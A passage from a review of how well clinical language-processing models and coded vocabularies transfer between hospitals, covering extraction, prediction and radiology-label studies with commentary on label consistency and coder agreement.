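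|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (about 0.1) | 0.921 → 0.798 | 0.123 | 0.898 → 0.703 | 0.195 |
| LLaMA-2 (7) | 0.929 → 0.846 | 0.083 | 0.916 → 0.730 | 0.186 |
| LLaMA-3 (8) | 0.929 → 0.852 | 0.077 | 0.936 → 0.739 | 0.197 |
| LLaMA-2 (70) | 0.931 → 0.860 | 0.071 | 0.918 → 0.736 | 0.182 |
| LLaMA-3 (70) | 0.932 → 0.872 | 0.060 | 0.937 → 0.744 | 0.193 |

The largest LLaMA-3 model's score for extracting findings dropped half as much as BERT's between the two hospitals. Model size made almost no difference to the drop for modifiers, where every model lost between 0.18 and 0.20, although LLaMA scored higher than BERT at both hospitals.

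Part of that loss may come from the mix of modifiers. In the Texas test notes, 54% of the medical problems had a negation, compared with 19% in the i2b2 notes, presumably because outpatient templates list many symptoms that the patient denies. If negations are easier to find than dates or body sites, which seems likely, the pooled score will fall at a hospital where clinicians write fewer negations, and a larger model or better vocabulary would not prevent that.

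About half of the drop in scores for findings comes from the exact placement of phrase boundaries. When Hu and colleagues gave credit for any overlapping phrase of the right type, BERT lost 0.061 and the largest LLaMA-3 model lost 0.032. The labellers also disagreed during training, when the other four had F1 scores of 75% to 83% against the lead labeller, a medical student, for findings and modifiers together. They presumably improved before the main round of labelling, but with labels like these, differences of one or two points between models mean little.

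Some of the i2b2 notes also come from a hospital represented in the training data, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, whose MIMIC database supplied 25 of the training documents. In a cleaner comparison, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT and a LLaMA model on those 25 MIMIC notes alone. On other MIMIC notes, the two models performed almost equally at finding problems, tests and treatments, with F1 scores of 0.818 and 0.819. On the Texas notes, BERT's score fell to 0.661 and LLaMA's to 0.761. A hospital that chooses between systems by their scores at the developer's site can therefore easily choose the wrong one.

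A Japanese study, *Toward Cross-Hospital Deployment of Natural Language Processing Systems* (Shimizu, Nishiyama and colleagues, 2025), found a similar advantage for the larger model. The researchers trained models to find disease names in 148 published case reports and tested them on 100 progress notes. BERT's F1 fell 13.9 points, from 73.7 on case reports to 59.8 on progress notes, while that of a LLaMA-3.1 model with 8 billion parameters fell 8.6 points, from 78.4 to 69.8. In the reverse direction, from progress notes to case reports, BERT lost 24.2 points and LLaMA 14.7. GPT-4o, which the researchers prompted with one labelled example instead of training, lost only 3.5 points but started from 53.4.

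This study tests transfer between kinds of document, not between hospitals as the paper's title suggests. Ten physicians from different institutions each rewrote the same ten exam-style cases in the style of their own hospital's notes. The design is artificial, but because every physician wrote up every case, the researchers could separate the effect of writing style from the effect of the disease, which is an advantage over real records. LLaMA's scores varied little between physicians, whereas BERT did very badly on some physicians' notes. Both models' scores varied more between cases, and LLaMA's also dropped sharply on some of them. LLaMA, the larger model, thus performed well on new writing styles but less well on diseases that were not in its training data.

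Most of BERT's errors in the progress notes were phrases it wrongly marked as diseases. BERT and LLaMA found about the same share of the disease names (recall of 70.7% and 68.9%), but BERT's precision was 51.8%, compared with 70.8% for LLaMA. BERT marked "platelets" and "tumor markers" as diseases, and it extracted "Hb8" from a sentence about a haemoglobin of 8.1 and a nutritional disorder. A controlled vocabulary could plausibly have helped remove some of these errors. SNOMED CT puts blood cells and disorders in different branches, so a program could discard any phrase that maps to the wrong branch. This would not have recovered the nutritional disorder that BERT missed.

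Human agreement was modest here too. On ten of the progress notes, two experienced labellers marked exactly the same phrase for 61 of 87 disease names and overlapping phrases for 71.

The closest equivalent of the Minnesota and Mayo design for large models is a Colombian study. In *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 11 open models on notes from a psychiatric hospital in Manizales and tested them on 309 documents from another in the department of Antioquia. The same team of clinicians labelled both sets using one list of 136 concepts, such as "guilt" and "suicidal ideation". On the Manizales notes, the models had a macro-F1, which weights every concept equally, of 0.75 to 0.86. On the Antioquia documents, their scores were 0.02 to 0.16 lower, and the drop tended to be smaller for larger models.

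These losses are smaller than most of those in the Texas study, but the task was easier. A model only had to identify whether a document mentioned a concept, so it could not lose points for phrase boundaries. It also did not have to determine whether the patient had the symptom, and every model Hu and colleagues tested struggled with that kind of judgment.

A result from Switzerland is in the same range. In *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models*, researchers fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on records from the Inselspital in Bern and ran it unchanged on 250 MIMIC discharge summaries. Macro-F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.88. The researchers report that doctors in Bern often record a stroke patient's other conditions together in a section on risk factors, instead of listing each as a diagnosis. This may have contributed to the drop, since a model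 that has learned to look for such clusters may overlook a condition recorded separately.

### How much local notes help

In the experiment with 25 MIMIC notes, BERT also did about as well with a small local sample as with a much larger training set. It scored 0.818 on MIMIC after training on those notes alone and 0.810 after training on all 1,413 documents. The other 1,388 documents, nearly all from Texas, did not improve its score on the Boston notes, much as the first hospital's labels did not measurably improve CancerBERT's performance at the second. LLaMA's score did improve with the additional documents, from 0.819 to either 0.838 or 0.855. The correct figure depends on which model Hu and colleagues used for the small experiment, and their text and table disagree on this. A larger model seems better able to apply what it learned elsewhere.

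A small sample of notes contains many examples of common findings but few of rare ones. The 25 MIMIC notes contain 2,238 medical problems but only 20 phrases naming whom a problem affects. A model learns from these phrases to distinguish a patient's asthma from a father's. At Minnesota, labellers found 173 mentions of cancer stage in the whole collection, so 25 documents would have held about 20. A hospital that needs to extract a rare finding has to choose training notes that contain it rather than pick a few at random.

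Training on a hospital's own notes sometimes helps very little. *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026) compared two classifiers for recognizing self-harm visits at one hospital. The classifier trained on another hospital's notes had an F1 score of 0.772, and the one trained on the hospital's own notes scored 0.787. The difference may be small because the classifiers had only one question to answer and triage notes are short.

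Privacy rules and limited equipment restrict local training where it is needed. *Classification of kinetic-related injury in hospital triage data using NLP* (2025) describes a two-step procedure for hospitals that cannot send records off site and have few graphics processors for training. Developers do most of the fine-tuning on public MIMIC data using rented machines, then do a shorter round on site with the hospital's own notes.

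The local round of training takes little computing time. In the Texas study, training on the 25 MIMIC notes took 10.5 processor-hours for the largest LLaMA-3 model and 3.7 for BERT. Running the finished models on a large collection of notes takes far longer. The LLaMA model needed two high-end processors and about 36 seconds for each i2b2 note, while BERT needed one processor and 1.6 seconds. At those speeds, a million notes would take the LLaMA model more than a year and BERT less than three weeks. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend BERT to hospitals that already have many labelled notes and LLaMA to those that have few.

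## Whether models built on coded concepts transfer better than models built on local text

Besides fine-tuning a model on each hospital's notes, developers can convert every hospital's records to the same codes. If this removes local wording, a model trained on codes should lose less accuracy at a new hospital than one trained on the original text. To test this, researchers would have to train both models on one hospital's records and compare how much accuracy each loses at another. Most published comparisons include only part of that design.

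### A tie at one hospital

The Aachen heart failure system, described in *End-to-end pipeline for automated heart failure diagnosis*, is part of a direct comparison of codes with text. Programs used the records of 846 patients from one department to sort them into four groups: no heart failure, or one of three types defined by ejection fraction.

Their pipeline expands abbreviations and translates the German discharge summaries into English, because SNOMED CT has no complete German version. It then compares every run of up to 30 words with the descriptions in SNOMED CT and keeps the closest matches. It represents each patient as a weighted list of codes and adds every code's ancestors in the hierarchy, so that a rare, specific code still counts towards a broader and more common one. A support vector machine, a fairly simple classifier, uses this list to choose the patient's group. For comparison,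 the researchers fine-tuned medBERT.de, a BERT model for German medical text, on the original notes.

| Input | Classifier | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Record data only (such as age and laboratory values) | support vector machine | 57.1% |
| SNOMED CT codes from the notes | support vector machine | 63.7% |
| The notes themselves | medBERT.de | 63.8% |
| Codes and record data | support vector machine | 65.3% |
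| Notes and record data | medBERT.de | 65.3% |

The tie doesn't show which model would transfer better. The researchers trained each model on four fifths of the patients and tested it on the rest, rotating until they had tested every patient. A model that had learned the department's abbreviations and templates would benefit from them in every round. At another hospital the coded model might lose 3 points and the text model 10, or the reverse, and the Aachen scores would be the same either way. The coded pipeline also contains local knowledge, because the department supplied 110 entries for the German abbreviation dictionary it uses.

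The comparison is uneven even within Aachen. The notes run from one to five pages, but medBERT.de can process only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it probably processed little more than the first page of many of them. With the full text, it might have outperformed the codes.

Three cardiologists from the department also rated 120 of the pipeline's links, 40 in each of three SNOMED CT categories, as a complete, partial or absent match. They found 74% of the links correct, but their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.43 for clinical findings, 0.23 for procedures and 0.16 for body structures. The 0.16 overstates the disagreement because kappa falls when most links are correct, as it does when a finding is rare. All three cardiologists gave the same rating to 25 of the 40 body structure links. On the other 15, these specialists from one department did not all agree on how well the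 code fitted the phrase, though they contradicted each other outright on only three. They rated only links that the pipeline had made, so nobody measured how many findings it missed.

A program that links text to codes can lose accuracy on unfamiliar text. The Aachen linker had an F1 of 78.8% on a public set of intensive-care documents and 46.8% on abstracts of research papers. People also labelled the two sets differently, so the change in writing may explain only part of the gap. If the linker makes more errors at a new hospital, the classifier will receive less accurate codes there, even though the vocabulary is the same.

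### Structured records in a new system

Most tests of coded models on outside data have used structured records, such as diagnosis codes, laboratory tests and charted events. These records are easier to map to standard concepts than notes are, because each type of entry needs mapping only once, while a program has to interpret every mention in a note.

Jen Gong, Tristan Naumann and two colleagues at MIT published a test of this in 2017, and *Leveraging Text Representations for Clinical Predictive Tasks* (Naumann, 2018) describes it in detail. The researchers used the MIMIC intensive-care records, which span a 2008 change of record system from CareVue to MetaVision, two systems that often used different identifiers for the same event. They ran each item's short description through cTAKES to find the matching UMLS concepts. For "ankle brachial index left", they kept "ankle brachial index" and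 "left" and dropped the separate concepts for "ankle", "brachial" and "index".

They described each patient by how often each item, or each concept, occurred in the first 24 hours of intensive care. Simple statistical models used these counts to predict death in hospital and stays longer than 11.3 days. The researchers scored the models by AUC, the ranking score that Ferraro and colleagues also used for influenza.

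In the clearest case, a model trained on CareVue patients predicted long stays among MetaVision patients. Its AUC was 0.70 with all of CareVue's items, 0.74 with only the items that both systems used, and 0.77 with UMLS concepts. More than half of the improvement therefore came from discarding items that MetaVision lacked, which requires no vocabulary. Mapping items to concepts added the remaining 0.03, and in the other tests it added as little as about 0.01. When the researchers trained and tested within a single system, using concepts instead of items lowered the AUC by no more than 0.008.

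Since the hospital stayed the same, most of the benefit probably came from reconciling the two ways of recording data, although patients and treatments will also have changed between the two periods. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) point out in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* that experiments on MIMIC usually ignore the passage of time because of how the dataset was de-identified.

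In *Standard Vocabularies to Improve Machine Learning Model Transferability*, Kiser, Eilbeck and colleagues (2022) trained models on 5,775 operations at University of Utah Health to detect infections within 30 days of surgery. They then tested the models on 15,434 operations at Intermountain Healthcare, a separate organization with a different record system. Trained reviewers at both organizations had identified the infections using the same national definitions, so differences in labelling should have been small.

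Both organizations already recorded diagnoses in ICD and medicines in a commercial vocabulary called Medi-Span, and the researchers mapped the laboratory tests to LOINC by hand. Even so, 44.8% of the codes in the University of Utah's records never appeared in Intermountain's. Of the 87 ICD codes for urinary tract infection, for example, the two organizations used 26 in total and shared only 11. Kiser and colleagues therefore compared models trained on the detailed codes with models trained on broader groups, which combined all 87 codes into one. Every group in the University of Utah's data also occurred at Intermountain.

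| Infection | Cases at University of Utah | AUC with detailed codes, Utah → Intermountain | AUC with grouped codes, Utah → Intermountain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical site infection | 291 | 0.906 → 0.763 | 0.904 → 0.833 |
| Pneumonia | 44 | 0.953 → 0.683 | 0.994 → 0.973 |
| Sepsis | 175 | 0.964 → 0.890 | 0.948 → 0.883 |
| Urinary tract infection | 50 | 0.898 → 0.886 | 0.936 → 0.929 |

The average drop was about 0.125 with detailed codes and 0.041 with groups. Much of that difference comes from pneumonia, for which the University of Utah had only 44 cases, about 13 of them in its own test set. Without pneumonia, the average drops are 0.076 and 0.048. The study's confidence intervals are a few thousandths wide, which is far too narrow for so few cases. The evidence that grouping helps is strongest for surgical site infections, which had the most cases and where grouping halved the drop.

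Kiser and colleagues also trained models on the detailed codes that both organizations used. This alone produced about half of the improvement for surgical site infections and nine tenths of it for pneumonia, but it made the drop larger for urinary tract infections. As in the MIMIC experiment, a model loses a lot of accuracy when it relies on entries that don't exist at the new site.

AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. To flag individual patients, a model also needs a cut-off, and the cut-offs for sepsis transferred very badly. F1 for sepsis fell from 0.469 to 0.050 with detailed codes and from 0.419 to 0.092 with groups. Installed unchanged at a new hospital, either model would have been nearly useless as an alarm, despite an AUC of almost 0.9.

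Two hospitals can therefore use the same vocabulary and still describe the same patients with different codes. Grouping codes helps, as the ancestor codes in the Aachen pipeline may do, but it discards detail. Kiser and colleagues cite an earlier comparison, made without outside data, in which models using the same groups of diagnosis codes scored lowest and models using UMLS concepts scored highest.

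### Codes placed by meaning

A developer can use a language model to place codes with similar meanings close together, rather than grouping them by hand. *Large language models improve transferability of electronic health record-based predictions* (Kirchler, Ferro and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called GRASP. GRASP uses an OpenAI model to convert the written description of each medical code into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A neural network then takes a patient's history as a set of these embeddings and predicts the risk of 21 diseases and of death. The language model processes each description only once and is never given a patient's record.

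The researchers trained the network on 391,921 people in the UK Biobank, a British research database. They then ran it without further training on 253,991 people in FinnGen, a Finnish research project, and 386,755 patients of the Mount Sinai health system in New York. All three datasets used the OMOP Common Data Model, a standard set of database tables and vocabularies that lets the same program run on different hospitals' data.

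For comparison, they trained the same kind of network with random numbers in place of the embeddings, so it had no information about which codes were related. They also trained XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. They scored all three by the C-index, which resembles AUC but accounts for when people fall ill, and reported the gain over a model that used only age and sex.

Within the UK Biobank the gains were similar, at 0.081 for GRASP, 0.069 for the network with random numbers and 0.078 for XGBoost. GRASP had a clearer advantage at the outside sites, where its average gain was 88% higher in Finland and 47% higher in New York than that of the models without language information. The improvement was statistically significant for 12 of the 22 outcomes in Finland and 5 of 22 in New York. A comparison on British data alone would have missed most of this benefit, and for the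 same reason the tie at Aachen is uninformative.

Kirchler and colleagues also tested the effect of mapping by running a diagnosis-only version of GRASP twice on the Mount Sinai records, once with diagnoses mapped to OMOP's standard concepts and once with the original American billing codes. The average gain over age and sex was 0.056 with mapping and 0.036 without it. GRASP kept almost two thirds of its gain without mapping because it could use the descriptions of the original codes. The other methods could not use the unmapped codes at all.

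Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders*, replaced the codes in patients' records with their descriptions and gave the resulting text to general language models. Across 15 clinical tasks, predictions based on the models' output were about as accurate as those of a specialized model trained on health records. In systems like these, a vocabulary is useful partly because it gives each code a clear name that a language model can interpret.

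### Concepts extracted from notes

The OMOP Common Data Model also has a table for findings extracted from notes, called NOTE_NLP. Sharma, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *Developing a portable natural language processing based phenotyping system*, used it to store UMLS concepts that MetaMap had found in 1,249 discharge summaries. Each mention of a concept takes up one row. If a patient's history contained the phrase "shortness of breath", the main columns would look roughly like this:

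| Column | Content |
|---|---|
| note_id | the number of the note |
| section_concept_id | the number for "History of present illness" |
| snippet | a few words of the surrounding text |
| offset | the position of the phrase in the note |
| lexical_variant | "shortness of breath" |
| note_nlp_concept_id | C0013404 |
| nlp_system | MetaMap |

A researcher at another hospital with the same table could search for the code C0013404 without knowing how local doctors write about breathlessness. The table makes the output uniform, but it does not make the extraction equally accurate everywhere. Sharma and colleagues filled in the section column using 15 headings they compiled from their own documents. Rules of this kind failed when the Utah influenza program moved to Pittsburgh.

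Sharma and colleagues then trained classifiers to decide from the concepts whether each patient had obesity or any of 15 related diseases. The task came from a competition, so they could compare their scores with those of the best hand-written rules. When the correct answer depended on what the summary explicitly stated, the best classifier using concepts alone had a macro-F1 of 0.51, against 0.80 for the rules. When labellers could infer the answer from the whole summary, the scores were 0.61 and 0.67. Sharma and colleagues attribute the gap to rare answers, such as "questionable", with too few training examples. The classifiers also used only how often each concept occurred, and so probably had trouble telling a denied disease from a confirmed one.

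Macro-F1 rose to 0.79 and 0.65 when rules handled the rare answers and classifiers handled the rest. Much of the accuracy therefore came from the rules, which Sharma and colleagues considered the least portable part of the system. They describe the combined system as portable but tested it on a single collection of summaries.

Concepts can also omit useful information that the words contain. *Medical subdomain classification of clinical notes* (2017) tested classifiers that sort notes by medical specialty. Adding UMLS concepts to the words improved the results slightly, but the best classifiers still needed the words, partly because the extraction tools missed abbreviations and newly coined terms. Such terms are often local, so the words most useful at one hospital may transfer poorly to others.

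None of these experiments isolates the effect of mapping on transfer for clinical notes. That would require training one model on a hospital's notes and another on codes extracted from the same notes, then testing both on notes from a second hospital. The MIMIC, Utah and GRASP results make it plausible that codes would help, but they come from structured records, where a program doesn't have to find phrases, interpret abbreviations or recognize negation.

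More recent work has tested how well language models transfer, but without comparing them with models built on codes. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (2026) compares models fine-tuned to predict readmission on data from New York University's hospitals with models fine-tuned on MIMIC, testing both on MIMIC. The paper's own clinical model, Lang1, scored only 1.2 points of AUC higher when fine-tuned on MIMIC. A general Llama model of similar size scored 2.5 points higher when fine-tuned on the New York data, probably because there was more of it. If models can transfer this well without codes, mapping to shared codes has less room to improve accuracy, at least for predicting a single outcome.

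Developers of mapping programs have often not tested them on outside data either. *Natural language processing algorithms for mapping clinical text fragments onto ontology concepts*, a systematic review, lists several programs with no external validation. One of these, published in 2018, was nevertheless described by its developers as easily portable to other languages.

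## Chest X-ray reports from Boston and Stanford: the RadGraph test

Scores in a transfer test depend on the human labels as much as on the system. In the breast cancer study, less consistent labels may have lowered the scores at Mayo. For *RadGraph*, Jain, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) collected the data needed to see this effect. They trained a model on chest X-ray reports from Boston and tested it on reports from Boston and Stanford. Two radiologists independently labelled every test report from both hospitals.

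### Phrases and relations without codes

In the RadGraph scheme, labellers mark two kinds of phrase, called entities. Anatomy entities name body parts, such as "lung". Observation entities name things the radiologist saw or inferred, such as "effusion" (a build-up of fluid). Labellers also give each observation an assertion status of definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent.

Labellers then connect the entities with three types of relation. "Located at" links an observation to a body part, "modify" links a descriptive word to the entity it describes, and "suggestive of" links an observation to another that it implies. In the dataset's documentation, Jain and colleagues give the labels for a normal report that includes the sentences "The lungs are clear" and "There are no pleural effusions or pneumothorax" (air around the lung).

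| Phrase | Entity type | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| "lungs" | anatomy | none |
| "clear" | observation, definitely present | located at "lungs" |
| "pleural" | anatomy | none |
| "effusions" | observation, definitely absent | located at "pleural" |
| "pneumothorax" | observation, definitely absent | none |

RadGraph labels "clear" as a present observation, although it means nothing is wrong. It splits a pleural effusion, which is a single concept in SNOMED CT, into two entities and a relation. The entities have no codes, so if another radiologist wrote "fluid around the lungs", the labels would not connect those words to "effusions". RadGraph therefore tests how well extraction transfers when two hospitals share a label list and labelling rules but no controlled vocabulary.

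The researchers took 500 reports from MIMIC-CXR, the chest X-ray collection in MIMIC, and used 425 for training and 75 for choosing settings. One of three radiologists, each with at least eight years' experience, labelled each of these reports. The researchers tested the models on 50 more MIMIC-CXR reports and 50 from CheXpert, a collection from Stanford Hospital. The best of the 15 models they tried combined PubMedBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical papers, with a program that finds entities and relations together.

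### The model's drop and the radiologists' drop

An entity counted as correct only if its boundaries and type were right, and a relation only if its type and both of its entities were right. Jain and colleagues measured human performance the same way, by scoring one radiologist's labels against the other's.

| Measure | Boston | Stanford | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities, F1 between the radiologists | 0.988 | 0.928 | 0.060 |
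| Entities, model's F1 | 0.940 | 0.905 | 0.035 |
| Relations, F1 between the radiologists | 0.947 | 0.745 | 0.202 |
| Relations, model's F1 | 0.823 | 0.725 | 0.098 |
| Entities, kappa between the radiologists | 0.974 | 0.829 | 0.145 |
| Relations, kappa between the radiologists | 0.841 | 0.397 | 0.444 |

The model's score for relations was about 0.10 lower on the Stanford reports than on the Boston reports. The radiologists' agreement with each other fell by twice as much, so the model's drop may not be an ordinary failure to transfer. The model scored 0.124 below the radiologists at Boston and only 0.020 below them at Stanford. For "located at" relations in the Stanford reports, the model and the radiologists had the same F1, 0.779.

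The model scored lower at Stanford than in Boston, but its gap with the radiologists was also smaller, mainly because the radiologists disagreed with each other more. Concluding from the smaller gap that the model had nearly reached human level at Stanford is therefore no safer than concluding from its lower scores that it did worse there.

### What the radiologists disagreed about

Jain and colleagues sorted the disagreements into five kinds. The first concerns the direction of relations. In the phrase "bands of coarse linear opacity", one radiologist linked "bands", "coarse" and "linear" directly to "opacity". The other made a chain, with "bands" modifying "coarse", "coarse" modifying "linear" and "linear" modifying "opacity". Only the last of these relations appears in both versions, although the two radiologists marked the same words and presumably understood the phrase the same way.

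Tubes, lines and catheters caused the second kind of disagreement. For "pleural tube", one radiologist labelled "pleural" as anatomy and the other as part of an observation. Jain and colleagues prefer the observation label, because "pleural" describes the type of tube and the tube may be in the wrong place.

The third kind of disagreement concerns certainty. The phrase "with distal tip not clearly seen" can be read as meaning that the tip is definitely present or that its presence is uncertain. In the fourth, one radiologist marked "cephalad portion" (the part nearer the head) as one entity and the other marked it as two, although the instructions favoured smaller entities. The fifth covers phrases that have no single correct annotation under the scheme, such as "right greater than left pleural effusions".

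A controlled vocabulary would probably have settled a few of these cases. SNOMED CT separates devices from body structures, so a labeller coding "pleural tube" would have had to decide which it was. If the task had been to code the opacity, the direction of the arrows would not have mattered. But a code would not settle whether the tip is present or uncertain, because that is a question of assertion status.

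These disagreements were much more common at Stanford, and Jain and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The two collections may contain different shares of intensive-care patients, which affects what the reports describe. The Stanford reports also put the relevant information in fewer sentences. The radiologists marked something in 92% of the sentences in the Boston test reports and 71% at Stanford, but they marked more words per report at Stanford (31 against 26). Annotated sentences therefore averaged about 5.4 marked words at Stanford and 4.6 at Boston. When a sentence has more marked words, there are more possible relations between them and more chances to disagree.

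The Boston test set may also have been unusually easy. Women account for 90% of its reports and Black patients for 62%, compared with 45% and 16% in the training set. A random sample of 50 different patients would be very unlikely to differ this much, so the reports probably come from a small number of people with several X-rays each. Repeat reports on the same patient tend to reuse wording, which would make them easier for people to label consistently and for a model to label correctly.

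### Why the scores can't separate the two causes

Jain and colleagues scored the model against each radiologist in turn and averaged the two results. At Stanford, a program that copied one radiologist exactly would score 1 against that radiologist and 0.745 against the other, for an average of about 0.87. At Boston, its average would be about 0.97. The real model scored about 0.15 below these averages at both hospitals, so inconsistent labels could explain its whole drop from Boston to Stanford.

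The same scores could also come from a real failure to transfer. The radiologists probably disagreed most about the hardest phrases. If the model would have got those phrases wrong anyway, the disagreements lowered its score only slightly, and most of the drop must come from mistakes on Stanford's style of writing. Deciding between these explanations would require counting, across the disputed relations, how often the model gave one of the radiologists' two answers and how often it gave a third. An average F1 doesn't show this, but the count is possible because the published test set includes both radiologists' labels.

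The problem affects many of the transfer results described earlier, not only those from Mayo. Many studies had only one set of labels at the second hospital, or reported agreement for only one of the two sites. Such a study can't show whether a drop of 0.10 is mostly due to poorer labels.

### Relabelling the same reports

One way to test the role of the labels is to make them more consistent and rerun the experiment, as Liao, Heung and colleagues (2025) did with the same 600 reports in *CXRGraph*. They had noticed many inconsistencies in the RadGraph labels, which they attributed to the difficulty of writing a scheme that covers all the ways radiologists express themselves. RadGraph's radiologists had practised on only about 45 reports before they started labelling.

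Liao and colleagues added a "part of" relation, for phrases in which one entity belongs to another, and an entity type for positions such as "terminates 2.3 cm above", which often describe tubes. They also added attributes, such as whether an observation is normal and whether it has changed since the previous X-ray. Two annotators then went through all the reports together and settled disagreements by discussion, revising the scheme when new kinds of disagreement came up.

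A model trained on the new labels had a relation F1 of 89.5% on the Boston reports and 86.6% on the Stanford reports. The drop between hospitals was 2.9 points, compared with 9.8 in the original test. Entity F1 was 96.6% on the Boston reports and 96.1% on the Stanford reports.

This is good evidence that inconsistent labels caused much of the original drop, but it doesn't show exactly how much. The new labels came with a new scheme and a different model, and either could have improved transfer. The drop also didn't shrink for everything, since F1 for the new attributes fell from 94.0% at Boston to 89.8% at Stanford.

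Labels can also be consistent without being correct. Two people who discuss every report will produce labels that a model can learn, even if another pair would have made other choices. When Liao and colleagues converted their labels back to the RadGraph format, these matched the original relation labels only 77.3% of the time. Neither annotator is described as a radiologist; one had experience processing clinical data and the other had a medical background. They first labeled 50 reports independently, with an agreement of 91.0% on relations, but all 50 were from Boston and the annotators started from the existing labels. Nobody has measured how closely two people working separately would agree on the Stanford reports under the new scheme.

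*RadGraph-XL* (Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues, 2024) applied the original scheme to a larger set of 2,300 reports, 2,000 of them from Stanford. The reports covered CT and MRI scans as well as chest X-rays, and a third person settled disagreements between the two radiologists. On the 500 chest X-ray reports, all from Stanford, the two radiologists' average agreement was 53.58%. This percentage isn't comparable with the kappa or F1 figures in the original test, but it is further evidence that the scheme is hard to apply consistently to Stanford's reports.

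Delbrouck and colleagues also trained a model on their new reports together with the old ones and ran it on the original RadGraph test set. Its macro-F1 for relations was 0.694, compared with 0.692 for the 2021 model. Jain and colleagues reported 0.692 for the Stanford half of the test set, so the comparison probably concerns those 50 reports. If so, adding 2,000 Stanford reports barely improved performance at Stanford, where the two radiologists scored only 0.704 against each other. Unfamiliar wording is therefore very unlikely to have been the older model's main obstacle. The labels in the test set are a likelier one, although most of the added reports described scans other than chest X-rays.

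### Extraction on this scheme in 2026

Large language models still make many errors when they apply the RadGraph scheme, especially on relations. Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, ran GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on the 100 test reports. With five labelled examples in the prompt, the models had an entity F1 of 0.83 and 0.84 and a relation F1 of 0.50 and 0.49. Without examples, relation F1 fell to 0.27 and 0.23. The models presumably understood the reports equally well with and without examples, so the examples mainly taught them RadGraph's conventions, such as which way an arrow should point. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Shrestha and Kim describe all 100 reports as coming from Boston, though half are from Stanford, and they give no separate results for the two hospitals.

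Fine-tuning works better. In *A Study of Large Language Models for Patient Information Extraction*, Peng, Dong and colleagues (2025) reached a relation F1 of 0.851 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had further training on clinical text. Their models classified the relation between pairs of concepts without having to find the concepts first, so this score is not comparable with the 0.82 and 0.73 of the original test. Every model still had its lowest relation score on RadGraph, out of four datasets. This study, too, pooled the two hospitals.

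In *RadAnnotate*, Shetty, Goldman and Filkov (2026) trained four models, one for each type of entity, and left relations for future work. Over the whole test set, F1 was 0.91 for anatomy, 0.83 for present observations and 0.93 for absent ones, but only 0.62 for uncertain ones. The 2021 RadGraph model still had a slightly higher overall entity F1 than theirs (0.890 against 0.875), even though Shetty and colleagues tested each new model only on sentences that contained its type of entity.

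To save labour, their system accepts labels when the models are confident and sends the rest to an expert. With one of the stricter settings it accepted 140 of 255 "reports", which would cut the experts' work by 55%. These "reports" must be single sentences, because the test set has only 100 reports, which the researchers had split into 511 sentences. The share of complete reports that need no human check would be smaller.

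Uncertain observations were a problem in all these studies. GPT-4.1 had an F1 of 0.42 on them and Llama 4 Maverick 0.50, and Liao and colleagues' model reached 78.3% on consistent labels. Radiologists hedge in many ways, and even the two RadGraph radiologists agreed on uncertain observations with an F1 of only 0.757 at Stanford. A system that searches for suspected pneumonia needs this category most, so it needs a rule about which hedges count, which neither a better model nor a shared code can replace.

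### Twelve labels with codes

The RadGraph studies do not show whether radiologists would agree more if they used a short list of well-defined findings. REVEAL-CXR, a dataset from the Radiological Society of North America, gives a partial answer. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026) chose 12 labels, including "pleural effusion", "lung nodule" and "airspace opacity", and mapped them to terms in RadLex and SNOMED CT.

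GPT-4o extracted abnormal findings from radiology reports, and a smaller model matched them to the 12 labels. Seventeen chest radiologists from 10 institutions in four countries then judged the suggested labels for 1,000 X-rays, with three radiologists per X-ray. They saw the images but not the reports. For 62% of the X-rays, at least two of the three radiologists did not fully agree with the suggested labels.

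Wei and colleagues calculated kappa between the individual radiologists and the majority vote for each label. Kappa was above 0.7 for nine of the 12 labels and highest, at 0.81, for hiatal hernia (part of the stomach pushing up into the chest). It was 0.65 for aneurysm and 0.63 for lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes). Both findings are rare in the sample, which lowers kappa. Rarity cannot explain the lowest kappa, 0.48 for airspace opacity, because the final labels include this finding for 85% of the images.

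All these values are probably too high. Each radiologist's vote counts toward the majority vote, so at least two of the three always match it. The radiologists also started from the same suggestions, which may have made their answers more alike.

The figures also mix two kinds of disagreement. Two radiologists can see different things in an image, or see the same thing and differ on whether the label covers it. Wei and colleagues cite earlier studies in which radiologists agreed poorly on airspace opacity, so the images probably explain part of the disagreement. But the label was also unclear. Its definition refers to air sacs filled with fluid, pus, blood or cells, while the instructions to the smaller language model gave atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) as an example. A radiologist who recognized a collapsed area could reasonably have accepted or rejected "airspace opacity". To separate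 the two causes, Wei and colleagues would have needed a second group to apply the same labels to the written reports.

The RadLex and SNOMED CT codes did not help the language models with such cases because the models' instructions did not include them. At least one code is also wrong. The mapping gives SNOMED CT code 39607008 for "lung nodule", but this code means the lung itself, according to Find-A-Code's *Lung structure 39607008*. A hospital that copied the mapping into its software would record a body part instead of a finding for every patient with a nodule.

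## How consistently people assign SNOMED CT codes

Hospitals can pool coded findings only if their coders choose the same code for the same finding. Several research groups have tested whether coders do this by giving the same text to more than one person and comparing the codes.

Chiang, Hwang and colleagues (2006), in *Reliability of SNOMED-CT Coding by Three Physicians Using Two Terminology Browsers*, had three physicians code 242 concepts from published ophthalmology cases, once in each of two browsers (programs for searching the vocabulary). All three chose the same code for 44% of the concepts with one browser and 53% with the other. The same physician's codes for a concept differed between browsers up to 55% of the time. The physician's medical knowledge and the case were the same both times, so much of the variation probably came from the search itself.

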